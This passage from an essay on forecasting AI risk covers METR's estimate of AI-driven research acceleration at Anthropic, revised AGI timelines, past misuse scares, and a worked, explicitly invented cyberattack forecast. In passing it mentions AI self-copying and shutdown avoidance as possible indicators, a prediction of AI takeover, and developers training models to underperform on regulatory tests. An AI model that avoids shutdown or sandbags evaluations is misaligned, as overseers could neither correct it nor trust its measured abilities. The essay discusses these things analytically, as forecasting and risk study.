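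METR published its own estimate on the same day. A small team had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and had interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

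Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside assessment with wide access is still better than a company's word alone, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about documents they can't see.

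Anthropic then revised its own position within days on whether it had met a threshold for accelerated research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation is a plausible cause. In the first filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thought it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

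A threshold that includes expectations lets a company act before the danger arrives. But outsiders cannot test an expectation unless the company also says how fast it expects progress to be, and by when. Anthropic had updated this threshold shortly before the August report, so its February and November statements measure progress against different versions of the threshold.

An older forecast by the company will be easier to judge. In 2025 Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", roughly a system as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. The forecast remains undecided until that date passes. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sets out what would count as success and predicts that events will clearly falsify the forecast by mid-2027. It also criticizes the company for implying a probability above 50% in some statements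 and being vaguer in others.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also documents an underestimate. Its author had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now estimates that they are about 20 times as long. Because the original estimate was a number, readers can see that it was too low by a factor of about five.

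### Back to 2027

METR's report led the *AI 2027* team to its sharpest revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that, unless someone deliberately slows development, a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance that it would come before 2029. The authors also gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028.

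They reasoned that if progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI is speeding up progress about 1.7 times (on a logarithmic scale, 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They estimated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, AI's effect on research had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario.

Several simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median arrival date was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the dates later, because growth from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is slower than the model's usual growth leading up to 1.7.

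The size of the revision should depend on how reliable METR's report is. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Suppose, using invented figures, that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The report should then raise a 4% probability to 25%. If METR would wrongly report a doubling only 2% of the time, the probability rises to about 63%. Keeping only the model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up treats that figure as certain. The forecasters had other evidence and good reason to doubt their model, so a large revision was justified, but the February 2027 result deserves less weight than the others. Starting from METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.3.

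Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then decided that people were revising their forecasts too quickly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that more computing power for experiments, as opposed to training, probably explains some of the acceleration. He also points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI to take decades often accept that AI will automate its own research, but think progress elsewhere will depend on data that is slow to collect. METR's report gives them no reason to revise their view of progress elsewhere.

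This second objection seems the stronger. It weakens the forecast that AI will reach expert level at everything before 2028, but not the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The team has also changed its main milestone twice, from a "superhuman coder" in April 2025 to the Automated Coder and then to the superhuman researcher. Each change had a reason, but anyone scoring the forecasts now has to follow three definitions. The same post calls for a pause in AI development, and if companies or governments agree to one, the forecast's condition will not be met.

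### Warnings of misuse that looked too strong

Other forecasters overestimated how soon AI would do harm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company warned that people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam, and at first released only a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

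Withholding GPT-2 could have prevented a flood of fake news only for a short time. Two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own copy in August 2019, and after November anyone could download the original. No flood of fake news from GPT-2 followed. The warning about that model was probably a false alarm, although OpenAI had given no probability and had described its decision as an experiment. People later used much stronger models for spam and fraud, so "right but early" is a fair defence of the general concern, but not of the claim about GPT-2.

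A more prominent warning came before the elections of 2024, which were held in countries with about half the world's population. In January the World Economic Forum's survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation, including those made with AI, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That month thousands of voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

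Several groups later examined how AI had been used in elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, of Princeton University, studied 78 cases of AI-generated political content collected by WIRED magazine. Half were not meant to deceive, as when candidates used AI to translate speeches or make campaign material. In most of the deceptive cases, someone could have made something similar cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British election and 11 during the French and European elections, and found no evidence that they had changed the results. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around major elections.

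None of these counts is complete. Collections of viral fakes miss private messages, and Meta has an interest in reporting a small number. People also acted on the warning, which may have averted some harm. American regulators banned AI-generated voices in automated calls in February 2024, and 20 technology companies promised to detect and label fakes. But if ordinary editing would have served the deceivers nearly as well, as Kapoor and Narayanan found, AI would have added little harm even without these measures. The warning about 2024 was probably too strong, though a study of that year's tools is a poor guide to what much more capable systems can do now.

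### Dates have moved more than the probability of catastrophe

Katja Grace and colleagues ran large surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023. In the first, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the second, they gave the same chance by 2047. The median answer to a question about the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something similarly bad, was 5% in both surveys.

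Those answers may be consistent. The probability of an AI catastrophe by some date is roughly the chance that dangerously capable AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it goes on to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe is 10%, and new evidence raises the chance that it exists by 2100 from 80% to 90%. The risk by 2100 then rises only from 8% to 9%. But if the same evidence raises the chance that it exists within five years from 5% to 50%, the five-year risk rises from 0.5% to 5%. Forecasters who come to expect such AI sooner should therefore usually raise their estimate of short-term risk a lot, even if they have learned nothing about how dangerous AI is. They may also want to raise the 10%, because people would have less time to prepare.

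Few forecasters publish separate estimates of when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, so it is hard to tell which estimate has changed. The November update from the *AI 2027* team gives new probabilities for two milestones but describes the danger in words, saying that companies are "not on track to align" a superhuman researcher. Press reports blur the distinction further. For example, the Guardian's headline about a delayed "destruction of humanity" described a change in expected dates.

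Some recent revisions concern the danger itself. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also worsened an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its safety filters. Both changes are welcome signs that the ratings can move, but "low", like the swine flu memo's "strong possibility", does not specify a probability.

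Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that, after METR's report, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Most researchers have given far later dates for catastrophe.

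## Writing an AI risk forecast that can be checked and changed

Ehrlich's predictions of famine and the wilder predictions about the year 2000 are more useful for learning how to write a forecast than for judging whether AI is dangerous. Many critics think warnings about AI sound like those predictions and expect them to fail in the same way, and the comparison has some merit.

### The comparison with past scares

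James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, places AI in "a series of panics, all of which have proven to be wrong". His list, in the center's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, includes the famines forecast in the 1960s, peak oil, and a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. The pandemic is a poor example because Lewis's count of 7 million COVID-19 deaths includes only those that countries reported. The World Health Organization has estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear war, which he considers a real threat to humanity's existence even though it never came, so by his own standard a danger can be real without ever causing a catastrophe.

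Ben Landau-Taylor makes a more careful case in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. He traces the pattern to the years after the First World War, when British politicians expected air raids to wipe out European civilisation. The next war killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the 17th century. He argues that in each later scare, thinkers showed that some catastrophe was possible, and then they or their followers leapt to the claim that it was coming soon. The most careful writers described only scenarios, so nobody could prove them wrong. The public lost interest in each predicted apocalypse after twenty or thirty years.

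Critics of a warning are right to focus on its leap from "possible" to "soon". But people have made and scored many dated forecasts of AI progress, and AI has mostly advanced faster than they expected. This is evidence that very capable AI may come soon, but not that it will cause a catastrophe, so Landau-Taylor's complaint still applies to forecasts of catastrophe.

Even a long list of failed warnings doesn't bring the probability of catastrophe close to zero. Suppose someone accepts ten failed scares as fair comparisons and knows nothing else about AI. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, adds one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary failed scare to the record. That gives a 1/12 chance of catastrophe, or about 8%. The rule is crude and probably overstates the chance of anything as extreme as extinction.

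A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence about a new hazard. Villagers whose valley has not flooded for a thousand years can infer a lot about the local rain, but almost nothing about a dam that engineers finished last week. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments from AI debates, lists six speakers who said that people underrate the danger, partly because the absence of a past catastrophe makes them complacent.

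The other main reply is that many of those giving the warning are leading AI researchers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) compares them with the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 because cold weather could damage the seals in its rockets. Managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. Price, a philosopher who once helped run a Cambridge centre for existential risk, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Nobody has objective probabilities for AI, but he points out that risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgements. He grants that the principle could forbid almost anything if tiny probabilities counted, but the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are not tiny.

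Price admits that the comparison is imperfect, since the engineers had designed the part they warned about. He also admits that major AI researchers disagree with the warning. His argument is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it can't establish how large the danger is or which precautions are worth taking.

### Who gains from a warning

According to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), the main people warning of an AI catastrophe are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies building AI. On this account, their warnings work as marketing because investors will want a share of a technology powerful enough to destroy civilisation.

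This overstates how much of the warning comes from companies. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, many of the experts who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI were independent of the industry. Public bodies that sell no AI have also given warnings, though about cyberattacks rather than extinction. The US National Academies expect AI to favour cyberattackers over defenders in the near term. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, took the same view in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026).

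A company also has reasons both to give warnings and to withhold them. A vague warning about future AI can make its products seem impressive, but a specific warning about the model it sells today can drive away customers and attract regulators. An admission that a current model is dangerous is therefore better evidence than a speech about superintelligence. A warning that a company would have given whether or not the danger was real is not evidence either way.

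A forecaster should state who pays for the forecast and who would gain if people believed it. Security firms sell protection against the attacks they predict, much as consultants before 2000 sold fixes for the Y2K failures they predicted. Safety organisations raise money from worried people.

### Why AI is harder than the past cases

The Y2K warning had a deadline, and within days of it everyone could see that the banks still worked. A warning about dangerous AI can stay "undecided" for decades, because nobody knows when the danger should have appeared. AI developers also have no agreed fix, whereas programmers knew how to correct a two-digit year and manufacturers had substitutes for the CFCs in spray cans.

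Forecasters disagree even about a narrow danger such as a computer worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Halstead and Righetti (*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, 2026) asked about 20 security experts and superforecasters how the risk would change if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the rare kind of attack code that the worst worms need. In that scenario, the median expert's probability of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 rose 3.5-fold, to 41%, and the median superforecaster's tripled, to 15%.

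Those figures assumed that anyone could download the AI without safeguards. The survey also covered the policies of keeping the AI behind a company's filters and giving vetted defenders access four months before everyone else. The median respondents thought each would reduce the risk, but people disagreed widely about how much, and several doubted that four months would be enough.

Forecasters also have few repeated events to learn from. Since 2009, only two data-destroying worms have done at least $1 billion of damage. Halstead and Righetti convert this into a rate of about 13% a year. But both worms struck within about two months of a single leak in 2017, using tools stolen from the same American spy agency. If they count as one event, the rate is about 6% a year.

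AI also changes faster than people can survey opinions about it. The median respondents expected AI to give hackers this ability between 2029 and 2032, and Halstead and Righetti think those dates already look too late. Much of the best evidence about new models belongs to the companies that profit from them.

### An invented forecast

A forecaster can still be precise about a danger like this. Everything in the following example is invented, including the probabilities. On 1 January 2027 a forecaster publishes a claim about the 18 months from 1 July 2027 to 31 December 2028:

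> A single cyberattack will cost organisations in Britain more than £5 billion, and an AI system will have found the flaw the attack exploited or written the code that exploited it. The probability is 12% if the safeguard is not in force by 30 June 2027, and 4% if it is.

The safeguard is a rule in Britain, the United States and the European Union. If an AI model passes a set hacking test, its developer must give vetted software companies access to it for four months before releasing it more widely. The 18 months begin the day after the deadline for the safeguard, so every attack clearly belongs to one branch of the forecast.

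If a forecast is loosely worded, a minor incident could fulfil it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before July 2026. Its definition was long and careful, yet a two-hour outage or a loss of just over $1 million could count as significant. A credible report that called the attack "AI-assisted" was enough to establish the role of AI. The final crowd forecast was 4%, and no such attack happened. With thresholds that low, though, a "yes" might have reflected how journalists use the phrase "AI-assisted" more than it reflected the danger.

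A strictly worded question can exclude the kind of event people had in mind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as restricting a first release because Anthropic had already released both models.

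The forecaster can find such problems before publishing by asking two strangers to apply the definition to the same ten past attacks. If they disagree about which ones count, the definition needs rewording. The requirement that attackers use AI will also become less useful over time. If nearly every attacker uses AI by 2028, the requirement will exclude almost nothing, and the forecast will be about large cyberattacks in general. The forecaster should therefore also publish a probability for any attack of that size, and track whether the two probabilities converge.

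### The judge

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyberattacks from 1 to 5, will decide whether the cost passed £5 billion. IT Brew (2025) reports that a category 5 attack costs more than that and affects over 136,000 organisations. The Centre put the cost of the 2025 attack on the retailers M&S and Co-op at £270 million to £440 million, or category 2, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2*. It put that year's attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at £1.9 billion, or category 3, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*. The forecast is therefore about an attack more than twice as costly as either.

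This judge also has interests of its own. An insurer and a law firm launched the Centre, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale*, and insurers may write its categories into their policies, so its rulings could decide who gets paid. The Centre rates the cost of an attack but not the role AI played in it, so the forecaster names three investigators from different organisations to judge AI's role and accepts a majority verdict.

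Early damage estimates often change, so only the Centre's latest figure as of six months after the attack counts. The forecaster also names a substitute for each judge in case one shuts down, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative has, leaving only a read-only archive. Late rulings and split votes suggest a problem with the definition or the judge.

### The two branches

The forecaster thinks the governments have a 50% chance of adopting the safeguard, so the headline probability is 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 4% = 8%.

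Researchers have already published forecasts in this form. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. Two safeguards together would bring the risk back close to 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

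A larger survey defined its event more vaguely. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham reports that experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. That number fell to 5 if people made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "comparable" intangible damage, and no judge could measure the intangible damage.

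The branches can mislead if governments adopt the safeguard because the danger has grown. Attacks might then be more common with the safeguard than without it, just as fires are more common on streets with fire engines. So the forecaster states that the 12% and the 4% describe the same world, differing only in whether the safeguard is adopted.

Governments may also adopt the rule only partly, for example in two of the three places. The forecaster said in advance that this would count as not having the safeguard, but 12% would probably be too high. The forecaster can handle this honestly by adding a third branch and marking it as new.

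### An early indicator

An indicator is an event that the forecaster names in advance because it would change the forecast. In this example, the indicator is an independent trial finding, by 1 April 2027, that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers can write top-level attack code with AI's help. Halstead and Righetti's survey includes a similar result. The forecaster gives this indicator a 40% chance of occurring if the £5 billion attack will happen and a 20% chance if it will not.

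If the trial gives that result, the forecaster's odds of an attack double. A probability of 12% means odds of 12 to 88, which become 24 to 88, or 21.4%. The 4% probability rises to 7.7%. If the trial finds no such effect, the odds fall by a quarter (60% / 80% = 0.75), so 12% becomes 9.3% and 4% becomes 3.0%. Publishing both updates before the trial commits the forecaster to lowering the forecast if the trial finds no effect.

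Forecasters have checked and updated their predictions about AI and biological risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to do laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The median forecaster expected 12% of those with only the internet to complete the three main tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group completed them. Among the 65 people who answered again afterwards, the median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also gave the probability they would assign if a new trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without, and the median was 0.7%.

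Indicators have limits. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that such trials can measure only today's AI systems. It is also unclear how well anyone can choose numbers like the 40% and 20%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, leaves open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI ability helps with a given step of a cyberattack.

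An indicator that depends on a company's own test results may never appear. Some respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analysed expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. They overestimated this reluctance, but a trial that someone else runs and has promised to publish would be safer. If indicators keep appearing but even small AI-enabled attacks stay rare, the forecaster has probably given the indicators too much weight.

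### When the warning works

On 1 April the trial gives the worrying result. The forecaster publishes the new figures, governments become alarmed, and the chance that they adopt the safeguard rises to 95%.

| | Without safeguard | With safeguard | Chance of adoption | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 12% | 4% | 50% | 8% |
| After the trial | 21.4% | 7.7% | 50% | 14.6% |
| After governments react | 21.4% | 7.7% | 95% | 8.4% |

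The danger nearly doubled in each branch, but the expected government response hid the increase in the headline figure. Someone who saw only that figure in January and again after governments had reacted would conclude that the trial hardly mattered. A minister who found 8.4% reassuring and dropped the rule would face a risk of 21%. Comparing the branches shows that the rule now removes almost 14 percentage points of risk instead of 8, so the case for it is stronger than it was in January.

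The forecaster should therefore always publish the figures for both branches and the chance of adoption alongside the headline. After 30 June, when everyone knows whether the safeguard is in force, the headline becomes the figure for the branch that occurred.

### Reviews, the log and withdrawal

The forecaster reviews the numbers every quarter, and also within a week of any indicator being triggered. The European Systemic Risk Board has promised quarterly reassessments of its warning. Fixed dates matter because a forecaster who reviews the numbers only after bad news will mostly publish increases. Readers could spot this pattern from the dates in the public log.

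Each entry in the log gives the old and new figures for both branches and for adoption, and classifies the reason for the change as new evidence, changed judgement, a corrected error, a changed definition or the passage of time. The passage of time has its own category because it lowers the forecast even when the forecaster has learned nothing. If the risk is spread evenly over the 18 months, half of it will have passed by 1 April 2028, and the forecast should have fallen from 7.7% to about 3.9%. Without the label, readers could think the forecaster had changed their mind. If the forecaster later moves the end date to 2030, that is a new forecast, and the old one should still be scored.

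The forecaster also needs a stopping rule, as the swine flu planners did. The rule here is to withdraw the warning if the figure for the current branch falls below 1% for reasons other than the passage of time. Each failed trial cuts the odds by a quarter, so it would take eight independent failures in a row to bring the figure from 7.7% to below 1%.

Smaller attacks are a better test because there are more of them. Suppose a forecaster expects about six AI-enabled attacks costing over £100 million, the smallest the Centre rates, in 2027 if the large attack is coming, and about two if it is not. If such attacks occur at random, seeing one or none is about 23 times as likely if the large attack is not coming, so that result would reduce the probability of the large attack from 7.7% to about 0.4%. The forecaster would then withdraw the warning for a world with the safeguard, but this would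 not show that the safeguard was unnecessary.

### Claims that cannot be scored

None of this works directly for forecasts of extinction. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecast, and most people who make forecasts to 2100 will die before then. Forecasters have therefore looked for intermediate indicators.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had helped to find the worried group. After eight weeks, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds the most. One strong candidate was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous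 abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But they expected one of the best questions to narrow a 22.7-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points.

One answer can't move a sceptic's forecast far. Going from a probability of 0.12% to 20% means raising the odds about 200-fold, which takes eight independent indicators that each double them. Still, the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their forecasts, while theoretical arguments usually did not. Indicators give the two groups evidence to examine besides each other's reasoning.

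Forecasters who predict the indicators correctly may still be wrong about the risk of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, there was no clear link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk. Indicators can also become unreliable. If a high score on a test triggers regulation, developers have a reason to train their models to do badly on that test, which may not make the models safer.

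This objection holds for the final claim, but a forecaster can divide the claim into steps and say which ones events can test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 60% chance that AI outperforms experts at nearly everything by 2050, a 20% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 25% chance that this leads to extinction. The product is 3%. If such AI arrives by then, the first step becomes certain and the product rises to 5%. Its arrival gives some support to the forecaster's first estimate but doesn't test the other two.

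*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* divides the question similarly. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. By 2030 people should know roughly which of these forecasts applies, but not whether it was accurate.

The same survey included a smaller event that people can score, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it ever happens, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031.

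### What official and company reports leave out

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads and more than 100 other experts contribute to, reviews the evidence on what AI can do and where experts disagree. It does not give its own probability of a catastrophe. The European Systemic Risk Board's warning defines its terms, including "exploit", but also gives no probability. The Board expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the "short-to-medium term", but the warning gives no end date for that period and names no finding that would lead the Board to withdraw it.

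AI companies' safety policies contain something close to an indicator. They name an ability, such as helping a novice build a weapon, and commit the company to stronger safeguards if a model has it. Readers learn what the company intends to do, but not how likely it thinks the harm is. Anthropic's risk reports also rate the risk, but with a word such as "low" rather than a number.

A company could print a range beside that word, with one figure given its current safeguards and another if they fail, and keep its old figures on the same page. These numbers would be rough, and the company would have reasons to choose low ones. But Halstead and Righetti obtained theirs from about 20 people, and outsiders can at least compare a low number with what happens.
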